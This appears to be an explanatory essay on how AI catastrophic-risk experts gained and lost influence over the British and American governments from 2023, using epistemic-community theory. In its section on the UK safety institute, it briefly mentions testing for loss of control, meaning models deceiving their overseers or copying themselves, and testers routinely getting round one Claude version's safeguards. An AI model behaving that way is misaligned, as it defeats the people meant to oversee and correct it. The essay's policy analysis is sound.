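# The rise and fall of AI safety experts' influence on governments, 2023 to 2025

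## Who were these experts, and when does theory say governments listen to them?

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a loose network of researchers and policy specialists who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe gained unusual access to governments. Within a year of the release, they had helped the British government to set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, hold an international summit at Bletchley Park and found an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Some of their ideas also entered American and European rules. By February 2025, Donald Trump was back in the White House, France had hosted a summit in Paris with other priorities, and the network had lost much of its access, although several of the institutions and ideas survived.

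The best known of these people are academics. Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the field's standard textbook. Others work at policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at Oxford, or at organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test what AI models can do and how they behave. Others work on safety inside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the companies that build the models. These catastrophic-risk experts ("the experts" from here on) fear that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, could help someone kill large numbers of people or could escape human control, so that people can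 no longer direct, correct or stop it. AI ethics researchers mainly study the harms that AI already does, such as discrimination and surveillance, and many regard talk of catastrophe as a distraction from those harms.

The experts' eminence alone does not explain why ministers started to listen. Russell published a book-length warning, *Human Compatible*, in 2019, but no government founded an institute in response. Long before ChatGPT, political scientists had developed a theory of when experts gain influence.

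### What makes a group of experts an epistemic community

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the theory its standard form in *Introduction* (1992), the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. The theory's central term is the epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy makers need. Its members can come from several disciplines, but they share four things. The first is a set of values that gives them a reason to act. The second is a set of causal beliefs, drawn from their study of the problem, about what produces the harm and which policies would reduce it. The third is their own standards for weighing evidence. The fourth is a policy enterprise, a set of practices that they direct at the problem because they believe this will make people better off.

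Three of the four are fairly easy to describe for the AI experts. The value is preventing mass death, the causal belief is that AI systems are gaining abilities faster than people are learning to control them, and the policy enterprise includes testing powerful models and overseeing the companies that train them. The tests of validity are harder to describe. Some of the experts reason from theory about systems that do not yet exist, while others run experiments on current ones, and the two groups may not accept each other's evidence.

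Haas uses the four criteria to distinguish epistemic communities from other groups. An interest group has common aims but no common causal analysis. A profession has a body of knowledge but no agreed values about what to do with it, so economists as a whole are not an epistemic community, though a school of Keynesians might be. Bureaucrats tend to defend their missions and budgets. Haas also expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate if facts undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. In the special issue's study of whaling, M. J. Peterson treated whale scientists as the epistemic community and distinguished them from whaling industry managers and environmental campaigners. The withdrawal test is hard to apply to people who predict a disaster that has not happened, because it is unclear which observation should make them withdraw.

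Observers dispute whether the AI experts form an epistemic community, and the dispute is harder to settle because academics often use the term loosely. In her 2011 handbook chapter *Epistemic Communities*, Claire Dunlop counted 638 publications that cited Haas's essay and found that few checked the four criteria. Most used the term as a metaphor for any group of experts who give policy advice.

Haas wanted to explain experts' political influence, which is separate from whether they are right. He wrote that epistemic communities do not necessarily produce truth.

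### From shock to routine

Officials handle new problems with old procedures and often fail to notice how little they understand. Haas argues that it usually takes a crisis or shock to make them look for help. A shock here is an event that makes decision makers doubt their understanding of an issue, whether or not it does any damage. Experts can cause one themselves when a scientific advance or a report reaches the news and alarms both the public and politicians.

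The resulting uncertainty is about how some physical or social process works, how it connects with other processes, and what would happen if leaders intervened, not just about a single fact or forecast. Haas quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who observed that decision makers can at most list the possible outcomes, without putting probabilities on them. The uncertainty also makes it hard for leaders to tell who their allies are or which position will keep them in power, and the usual procedures may stop working.

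So governments seek advice, and the experts who answer get to frame the problem. They explain causes and effects, point out links with other issues, help a government work out its own interests, and propose policies. Much of their power at this stage comes from ruling options out, since a minister may never see an option that experts have called unworkable.

Some of them then take posts in advisory bodies, regulators and ministries. Haas considers this step very important because a community that gains bureaucratic power can make its influence part of the institution. Officials then keep using the community's way of seeing a problem largely out of habit, without deciding afresh each time. He mentions the Norwegian oil ministry, which in the 1970s applied to offshore rigs the same safety regulations it had earlier applied to tankers.

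Haas also allows for a less flattering account of the same sequence. Scholars of organisations expect leaders to defer to whoever offers credible technical advice, but scholars of politics expect them to defer only to advice that serves ends they already had, and to blame the experts if the policy goes wrong. Dunlop gives the example of the Delors Committee, a group of monetary experts that supplied the technical means for a monetary union European leaders already wanted. Yet Haas thinks that experts whom a government recruits for political cover sometimes move policy towards goals the government never had in mind.

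### The nuclear precedent

*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces the whole sequence in the history of nuclear arms control. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so leaders in Washington could not learn from experience how one might start or how to prevent it. They depended on theories and abstract models that a fairly small group of Americans produced. Some were physicists who had worked in the wartime weapons laboratories. Others were economists and mathematicians, several of them at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. One of these, Albert Wohlstetter, studied how vulnerable American bombers and missiles were to a surprise attack. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out steps that two enemies might each take to make such an attack less tempting.

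The shock was the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower responded by bringing scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. Jerome Wiesner, one of its first members, had just directed the staff of a government study of defence against nuclear attack. Wiesner recalled, in a passage Adler quotes, that the study had convinced him no defence could really protect the American population in a global nuclear war. He later became President Kennedy's science adviser.

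The arms control experts argued that defences against missiles could make war more likely, because a country that had them might be tempted to strike first and its rival would build more missiles to get through. Adler notes that most of the military leadership found such theories odd. The American government nevertheless eventually adopted the experts' ideas as the basis for negotiations, and the ideas spread to the Soviet Union. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each of them to two missile defence sites. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

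Two features of the case matter for AI. First, Adler describes the arms controllers as several factions with enough common ground to stand together against their rivals, including strategists who thought a nuclear war could be fought and won. An epistemic community can evidently be influential despite a good deal of internal disagreement. Second, the experts had no way to test their central theory, yet policy makers came to treat it as proven.

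An undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *linkpost the emergence of cooperation*, recommends Adler's article and says his scientists and strategists resemble the effective altruism community in many ways. That movement looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and its donors paid for some AI policy positions in Washington. One difference is that people in the 1950s knew what a nuclear warhead did to a city and had to guess how leaders would behave, while critics of the AI experts doubt the danger itself.

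### Why consultation is not yet influence

Mai'a Cross's *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (2013) revised the theory so that it depends less on crises. She argues that uncertainty is the normal condition of international politics. A crisis makes a government more likely to consult experts, but not necessarily to follow their advice, and experts may need to have established themselves beforehand to be consulted at all. In her account, a community's strength depends heavily on its internal cohesion. She proposes to measure this by how selective the group's recruitment and training are, how often and how informally members meet, how firmly they hold to common professional norms, and how far they identify with one another. A group does not have to be strong on every measure, but she expects it to be more persuasive the more cohesive it is overall.

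Experts can have more influence on governments when they agree, as happened with cholera. For much of the nineteenth century, scientists disagreed about whether a microbe or foul air caused the disease. Cross recounts that they reached a consensus in the late 1890s, which allowed governments to adopt international sanitary guidelines for the first time.

She also listed the conditions that earlier studies had linked to success. Experts do better when policy makers are unhappy with past policy, when the experts can reach all the top decision makers, and when they shape the terms of the early debate instead of trying to swing the final decision. They also do better when rival networks are less united, when their proposals fit the norms of existing institutions, when they have respected numerical data, and when the problem concerns natural systems more than social ones. The AI experts were at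 a disadvantage on the last two conditions, because they had no long record of measured disasters and because the course of AI depends on companies and states as much as on the machines.

Cross also responds to David Toke and Ronald Krebs, who think that scholars have exaggerated the influence of epistemic communities by assuming that they can easily reach the people in charge. Krebs adds that members may be pursuing their own careers or their countries' interests. Part of her answer is that many epistemic communities are already inside government, where access is not a problem. She also argues that experts whose goals come from something other than their knowledge lose authority with the people they advise.

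### Five predictions

Five predictions about the AI experts follow, some of them straight from these authors and some by inference.

1. Access rises after a shock. Haas states this directly, and Cross grants it for consultation though not for influence. Meetings and appointments should cluster after November 2022; a steady climb that began years earlier would count against it.

2. Governments choose groups that already have a shared diagnosis. This combines Cross's hypothesis about cohesion with her point about standing acquired in advance. That governments will pick such a group over its rivals is an inference. The prediction fails if officials mostly chose people with no common analysis and no proposals ready.

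3. Influence lasts where members hold official posts. This is Haas's claim. It should show up as a difference between ideas that had an office behind them and ideas that had only speeches. Posts that a new president can empty in a week would be a hard case for it.

4. Influence falls when decision makers feel certain or when experts visibly disagree. The part about disagreement comes from Haas, who observes that when evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, politics tends to decide. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, publicly rejected their warnings in 2023, so the split was in view from the start. The part about certainty is an inference, made by running Haas's argument about uncertainty backwards, and Cross would resist it, because she thinks that very influential groups can shift policy even on questions that look settled.

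5. A new shock restores influence. This is also an inference, and the shakiest of the five. Haas concludes that a group, once in place, persists until later crises challenge its ability to give advice. A second crisis could therefore bring in somebody else, and the AI incidents of 2026 make it possible to check.

The fourth and fifth predictions allow for influence by counter-experts, qualified people who advise a government that the diagnosis is wrong or deserves less priority. Dunlop cites Jeremy Youde's study of South Africa, where a "counter-epistemic community" offered a different explanation of AIDS and proposed radically different policies.

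### What would count as influence

Testing these theories requires defining influence, which has at least four levels. The first is access, which means that decision makers hear the experts or give them posts. The second is vocabulary, where officials use the experts' terms, such as "frontier AI" or "loss of control", in speeches and declarations. The third is institutions, where a government creates a body with staff and a budget to do what the experts recommended. The fourth is binding rules, which are laws that companies must obey. Success at one level is poor evidence of success at the next, since a minister can use the term "frontier AI" in a speech about attracting investment.

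Influence is hard to establish at every level, because the experts had it only if a government decided something it would not have decided without them, and nobody can observe what would have happened had they stayed silent. Even when a government invites a Turing Award winner, it may do so more because of the prize than because of the warning. Crediting the members of the Delors Committee with monetary union itself would overlook the leaders who had already chosen that goal. The claim that the members shaped the union's design is much easier to defend.

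The opposite mistake is to look only at the final law. Dunlop warns that experts mostly work early in policymaking and usually affect the outcome indirectly, and that their ideas may keep shaping decisions long after they have left. She considers counterfactual analysis valuable and underused.

Haas calls the method straightforward but painstaking. The researcher identifies the members and their beliefs, traces what they did, identifies the credible alternatives that their advice ruled out, and considers what else could explain the decision. The researcher then compares countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, and the periods before, during and after their activity. For AI, the changes of government in Britain in July 2024 and the United States in January 2025 allow two comparisons over time. Both are imperfect, because the new leaders differed from the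 old in many ways besides whose advice they took.

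## How did ChatGPT open government doors in the spring of 2023?

Before ChatGPT, British officials had heard the experts' warnings and mostly set them aside. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the pattern back to 2016. A House of Lords committee discussed superintelligent machines in 2018 and decided that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane", such as bias, threats to privacy and the dominance of a few technology companies. In July 2022 ministers asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". In Washington, discussion of advanced AI was mainly about national security and competition with China.

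OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users, which made it the fastest-growing app in history. Unlike earlier AI systems that recommended videos or played board games, ChatGPT would attempt almost any task that a user could put into words, and politicians could try it themselves. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4. Even so, the British government wrote in a white paper that month that regulating such models would be "premature".

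ChatGPT's launch made politicians doubt how well they understood AI. It is debatable whether the launch was a crisis in Haas's sense, since there was no disaster to investigate. Between late March and the end of May, the experts and the company heads gave politicians several more reasons to doubt their understanding.

### From the pause letter to the extinction statement

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human survival. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It also listed longer-term measures, including new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, outside audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Bengio signed on 29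 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed, as did three DeepMind researchers, according to The Decoder. The institute eventually counted 31,810 signatures.

No government declared a moratorium, but the letter gave politicians an argument. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited it in a House of Commons debate and said that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. In the Lords, Lord Clement-Jones dismissed the government's plans as "toothless exhortation".

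On 1 May, news broke that Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had some regrets about his life's work. He asked for nothing specific, so his resignation is hard to connect to any one official decision, but it made the warnings harder to dismiss as the view of outsiders.

Three days later, Vice President Kamala Harris received the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google at the White House. The full list of participants (White House, 2023) includes the four chief executives and ten officials, among them the commerce secretary and the national security adviser, but no independent scientists. The officials wanted the companies to be more open about their systems, evaluate their safety, and secure them against attackers. The executives promised to keep talking. President Biden came in briefly and told them, "I hope you can educate us" about what was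 most needed to protect society, according to MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility*. The administration also announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes, as Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology's Risks* reported. The administration's list of risks covered safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but not extinction.

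On 16 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate subcommittee. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), is probably the best record of how ChatGPT affected legislators. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said they could not have held the hearing a year earlier because the technology had not yet entered public consciousness. Senator Richard Durbin, a Democrat, could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them". Altman suggested requiring companies to have a licence to develop or release models above some capability threshold. He agreed with Senator Lindsey Graham that a new agency should issue the licences and be able to revoke them, and he cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for international control. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, also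 wanted an agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed because she thought governments should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

The senators' concerns often differed from the experts'. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and called job losses his own "biggest nightmare". Altman answered the question about jobs. When Marcus pointed out that Altman had never said what his worst fear was, Altman said it was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". Much of the other questioning was about elections, copyright, local news and the legal immunity of social media companies. Several senators said that Congress had acted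 too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake, and this seems to have moved them at least as much as any theory about AI. The law firm Pillsbury listed four senators, from both parties, who supported the idea of an AI agency, but Congress did not create one in 2023 or 2024.

The shortest of the documents, released on 30 May, was a single sentence. Its signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Hinton, Bengio and Russell, professors from Chinese universities, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and notes that no leaders from Meta had signed.

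None of the three company heads had signed the pause letter. They could sign the statement because it did not call for a pause or any other specific action. The lack of specifics made the coalition much broader, but it left governments to decide what a global priority would involve. Britain was the first to try. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had met the same three executives in May, and in June he announced the Bletchley Park summit.

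### Why these experts were ready

The experts had been writing about the risks of AI for years. The Future of Life Institute could cite books by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Max Tegmark and Russell, all published before ChatGPT, and it issued policy recommendations on 12 April, three weeks after the date on the pause letter. The experts also had organisations and contacts. The letter's signatories included the head of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Ian Hogarth, the entrepreneur whom Sunak soon chose to lead his AI taskforce.

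Prior work cannot be the whole explanation, because the AI ethics researchers had done plenty of it too. The first footnote in the institute's letter cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Gebru and her co-authors responded to the letter by calling for attention to concrete, present risks instead. Another advocacy group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had also done extensive work. In the official record of its hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee printed a report of more than 1,200 pages from the center and a memorandum of about three pages from the Future of Life Institute.

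Unlike the ethics researchers, the catastrophic-risk experts had the agreement of the people who built the systems. A minister who doubted Bengio could ask Altman, who would also say the danger was real. The ethics researchers were accusing the same companies of doing harm, so they could hardly expect company heads to vouch for them. They were also warning about problems that officials already recognised, whereas ChatGPT looked like the beginning of something the catastrophic-risk experts had predicted. This explanation is an inference from who signed and who attended the meetings. The experts' access also depended partly on company heads, whom the White House and the Senate invited in May 2023. At the White House meeting, the person closest to being a member of the experts' network was Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which employs many safety researchers.

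Officials also had little knowledge of their own with which to judge what they heard. Durbin told the hearing that the Senate was "not designed" for rapid technological change. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* that 54% of the local officials they surveyed did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI.

### What changed in the press and among officials

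The same survey covers the periods before and after ChatGPT's release. Hatz and colleagues put identical questions to 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and townships in April and May 2022, and to a new sample of 504 in May and June 2023. The share who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%. But the researchers found no significant change in officials' answers to any of the questions about the effects they expected AI to have.

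So these officials wanted regulation more, although their understanding of the problem had not changed. That fits Cross's view that a crisis leads to consultation but not necessarily to agreement. The two survey waves had different respondents, and other events in those twelve months may have contributed, so the change cannot all be attributed to ChatGPT. County officials also do not write national policy, but the number of AI bills proposed in Congress rose too, from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023.

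In *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues studied who was leading the public debate about AI in the Swedish press. They searched the opinion pages of leading newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023, found 318 articles that mentioned AI, and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three academics, from economics, computer science and political science, divided up the articles and classified each by whether its core argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term or existential risk, or no risk.

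In the Swedish debate, publication increased markedly from January 2023. Across the whole period, 31 articles were about short-term risks, 11 about long-term risks and 32 about neither. People with a university post wrote or co-wrote ten of the 11 on long-term risk, while politicians wrote 14 articles, none of them about long-term risk. This supports the idea that experts can set the terms of debate while politicians are still forming their views. But the increase after ChatGPT was much larger for short-term risks, and very few experts wrote about long-term risk. A single mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles, and no computer scientist wrote any. The numbers are also small, and because the coders split the articles between them, one person will often have decided how an article was classified.

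The experts gained access in 2023 mainly by persuading other elites, and their warnings did not create a popular movement. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships or mental health.

### Did talk of extinction distract from present harms?

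The best-known complaint about this was a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The editors argued that such talk encourages countries to race for powerful AI and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of regulation. That month, Gebru also questioned the credibility of people who had invested heavily in AI and were now warning about it. The critics were right that the subject had spread widely, and *Big bang, low bar*, a philosophical reply to the editorial, lists the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament among the places where people had raised it.

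Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one version of the complaint in three preregistered online experiments in 2024. They showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain either no headlines or five news headlines with short introductions. The headlines were about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, depending on the group. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

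Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not reliably make them care less about immediate harms. In the second experiment, participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group of that third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

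This is good evidence about newspaper readers. But the critics were at least as worried about ministers, whose time and budgets are limited in a way that readers' concern is not. Nobody has run a similar experiment on ministers.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the political version of the objection into causal claims and find most of them unsupported. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, but ChatGPT itself is a simpler explanation than talk of doom. Executives dominate policy discussions, but they also did so in tobacco and energy, usually by playing down risks. Policymakers have not abandoned present harms, since Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. The researchers concede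 that some trade-offs are real. For example, cleaning bias out of training data may do little about the risk of extinction.

Their answer about executives is the least convincing. The hearing struck Durbin because the companies were not playing down the risks, and a chief executive who warns about his own product may well get a more trusting audience than an ordinary lobbyist. Their point about legislators is more convincing, at least for Washington in 2023. The senators spent most of their time with Altman on present harms. In July, Harris also met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders to discuss the risks of AI, and told them that choosing between innovation and protecting Americans was a "false choice", according to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023).

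## What did the experts build inside the British government, and what survived a change of government?

Ministers in London were at first more reluctant to act than the senators who questioned Altman. In its white paper of March 2023, the UK government said it was too early to regulate foundation models. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that a company trains on vast amounts of data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Researchers disagreed about how these models worked, what risks they posed and even what they could do, and ministers feared that early rules would stifle innovation and discourage businesses from using AI. Ministers treated the researchers' uncertainty as a reason to wait, whereas in Haas's theory such uncertainty leads governments to turn to experts.

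The white paper was bolder in one passage, where officials floated a legal duty to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computation and asked the public whether this was a good idea. Many of the experts later proposed the same thing. At least one idea now linked with them was therefore circulating in Whitehall before they had much access to ministers, which is a reason not to credit everything that followed to the events of that spring.

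### How an adoption project became a safety project

On 24 April, Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, and the first pilots would start within six months. Ministers wanted Britain to have a "sovereign" AI capability and hoped wide use of AI would raise productivity. They also promised Britain would set the world's standard for AI safety, but mostly presented safety as a way to win the trust of businesses and the public.

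A month later Sunak received Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) has the fullest account of the meeting. After polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks of AI. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told the magazine that he asked why they had signed a declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to the summit Britain was planning for November, and all three agreed to let the taskforce test new models before release.

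The published extinction statement and its headlines cannot have prompted the meeting, because the Center for AI Safety published the statement on 30 May, six days after the meeting. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) confirms the meeting's date as 24 May. Perhaps the three had already signed and Sunak had heard about it privately, or perhaps TIME's informants merged the meeting with a later conversation. Sunak did not need the published statement in order to raise the subject, because the official notice from the day of the meeting already lists "existential threats" among the topics, after disinformation and national security.

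It is less clear who thought of the summit. The official notice does not mention it. TIME reports that Sunak invited the executives, whereas Ritchie and colleagues write that the executives argued that Britain could lead a summit. The idea predates both accounts. The House of Lords committee that dismissed superintelligence in 2018 had also proposed a global summit on AI ethics, to be held in London by the end of 2019.

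About three weeks after the meeting, Sunak told a technology conference that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about risks, including the most extreme, and announced that the three companies would give Britain early or priority access to their models. On 18 June he appointed Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. He had signed the pause letter and written, in a passage Ritchie and colleagues quote, that "we are not powerless to slow down this race". In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers still spoke of economic opportunity, but they now called safety research before the summit a key focus and no longer mentioned pilots in public services. On 7 September the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce.

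The institution's purpose changed in the eight weeks between 24 April and 18 June, while its budget stayed the same. The experts, or the executives who echoed them, therefore had to persuade a prime minister to redirect one he had just funded, rather than persuade the Treasury to pay for a new one.

### Who joined

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself a start-up inside government in its first progress report. Hogarth wrote there that the technology department, with roughly 1,500 civil servants, had only one frontier AI researcher when he arrived in June. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused a doctorate in April to join, and Hogarth said he had "materially influenced" much of what the government had since done on safety. Eleven weeks after Hogarth arrived, the team had more than 50 years of combined experience, though that could mean as few as ten people.

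Yarin Gal of Oxford became the taskforce's research director. David Krueger of Cambridge, who studies alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), helped plan the research. Some of the other recruits had worked at DeepMind or Microsoft. Others came from Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which all exist largely because of worries about advanced AI. The taskforce also partnered with ARC Evals, now called METR, to assess risks from models slightly beyond the frontier at the time, and with the security firm Trail of Bits to work on hacking. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined on secondment to develop tests of AI's social effects.

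The advisory board had seven members at first. Two, Bengio and Paul Christiano, were AI researchers from the experts' network. Christiano had led alignment work on language models at OpenAI. Three were national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The other two were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and Matt Clifford, an investor who was also preparing the summit for Sunak.

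Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and the taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came straight from running Sunak's domestic private office. The experts now had posts, a budget and a short route to the top of the government, which is the step Haas considers most important. The recruitment also fits the prediction that governments pick a group with a shared diagnosis. But ministers who wanted to test whether a model could help to build a weapon or copy itself to other computers had few candidates to choose from, because few people outside that group had ever tried to measure this.

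### Conflicts of interest and missing voices

Hogarth had invested in the industry he was now supposed to examine. In the notes to his appointment, the government said he had agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, and promised regular checks as the taskforce's work changed. It did not list the holdings there or say when he would sell them. The department's ordinary rules on conflicts, including those on jobs people may take after leaving, applied to every appointment.

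These rules deal better with shareholdings than with professional ties in a small field. Some recruits had worked for companies whose models the taskforce would test, and ARC Evals had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Hogarth argued that without a neutral third party, the companies would be marking their own homework. His argument is fair, since nobody else in government could do the tests, but it does not make the testers independent of their former colleagues.

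The other complaint was about who was missing. Shortly before the summit, trade unions and campaign groups wrote to Sunak that the event had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The advisory board had nobody who spoke for workers or consumers, and nobody known for studying discrimination. In its defence, the taskforce had chosen Stokes-Lampard to speak about the use of AI on the front line of society, and it had secondees working on social effects. Ministers also gave the taskforce's successor a remit that included bias, privacy and manipulation. These responses concerned which subjects the government would study, although the critics had mainly asked who would be included.

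### What access to the models meant in practice

When Sunak announced the access agreement in June, his staff had agreed with the companies on the wording but not on the technical details. TIME reconstructed how the two sides worked those out.

The government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Having the weights would have let officials study the models' inner workings as well as their answers. Officials could also have used secure government computers to test the models on classified subjects, such as nuclear secrets, without the companies watching.

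The companies refused to hand over the weights. These were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from thieves. If they gave the weights to one government, others would ask for them too, including some undemocratic ones.

Officials then realised that they could run the tests they had in mind through a chat interface, while the model stayed on the company's computers. They dropped the request for weights and privately conceded that making it had been a mistake.

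The interface let a company watch the tests as they ran, and some researchers worried that the company might then adjust its model to hide dangerous behaviour and pass. In the eventual compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to require individual testers to identify themselves. The testers agreed not to type in anything classified and used harmless substitutes instead. Geoffrey Irving, who became the chief scientist, explained that a model able to give detailed advice on experiments with a harmless virus could give the same advice about a dangerous one.

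By January 2025 the testers had examined 16 models, at least three of them before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two people told TIME that the Gemini test found no significant new risks. Joint tests with the American institute showed that people could routinely get round the safeguards of one version of Claude. The British testers often kept their results private and would not say whether a company had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. It is therefore hard to name a release that they delayed or changed.

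Irving said the tests could find dangers but could not rule them out, and he thought some of the necessary experiments were possible only inside the companies. In September 2023 Hogarth had written that the companies had promised "deep model access" and that his researchers would study models' inner workings. Sixteen months later the researchers had neither the weights nor the right expertise to do this with frontier models. Irving said they would ask for the weights again, "more intensely", if they came to need them.

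The officials concluded from the negotiation that they should stay on good terms with the companies, which could end the testing at any time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies being tested, later praised the British testers for moving as fast as a technology start-up.

### What Bletchley and Seoul left voluntary

A few days before the summit, Sunak gave a speech at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. He pointed out that the only people testing frontier models were those who made them, but said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". He asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. The white paper had made the same argument in March. Sunak had come to accept much of the experts' account of the problem, but his position on regulation had hardly changed.

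The summit took place at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The hardest decision beforehand was whether to invite China. Some Conservative MPs opposed it, but Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean much less, and a Chinese delegation came. The Bletchley Declaration had 29 signatories, including the United States, China and the European Union. They recognised that frontier AI posed particular risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, that the harm could be serious or even catastrophic, and that countries needed to work together on safety. According to Ritchie and colleagues, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI and so belong to the network discussed here, this was the first time all the leading AI nations had made a joint commitment on the technology's global risks.

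The Declaration had no legal force and set no limits on any model. Several governments and companies also agreed at Bletchley to cooperate voluntarily on testing new models. The governments commissioned an international scientific report, chaired by Bengio, and planned further summits.

On the second day, Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth still as chair. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic welcomed the institute, as did Meta's president of global affairs. The German government was more reserved, saying that it noted the institute with interest and looked forward to exploring ways to cooperate. Donelan presented the plans to Parliament in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). In the foreword, she called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik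 moment for humanity", which is almost exactly how Haas and Adler would have described a shock.

The institute's mission was to keep Britain and humanity from being surprised by advances in AI. It would test models, do safety research and pass information between companies, governments and academics. One of its four testing priorities was loss of control, including whether a model could deceive the people in charge of it or copy itself without help. This concern was especially distinctive of the experts, and a G7 government was now paying people to test for it. But ministers were equally explicit that the institute would not act as a regulator, declare any system safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

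Pressure for rules continued. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, called Sunak an "inaction man" who had warned the public of grave dangers and then declined to act on them. In February 2024 the government conceded that every country would eventually want some mandatory rules for the most capable models, but it still thought existing regulators were enough for now.

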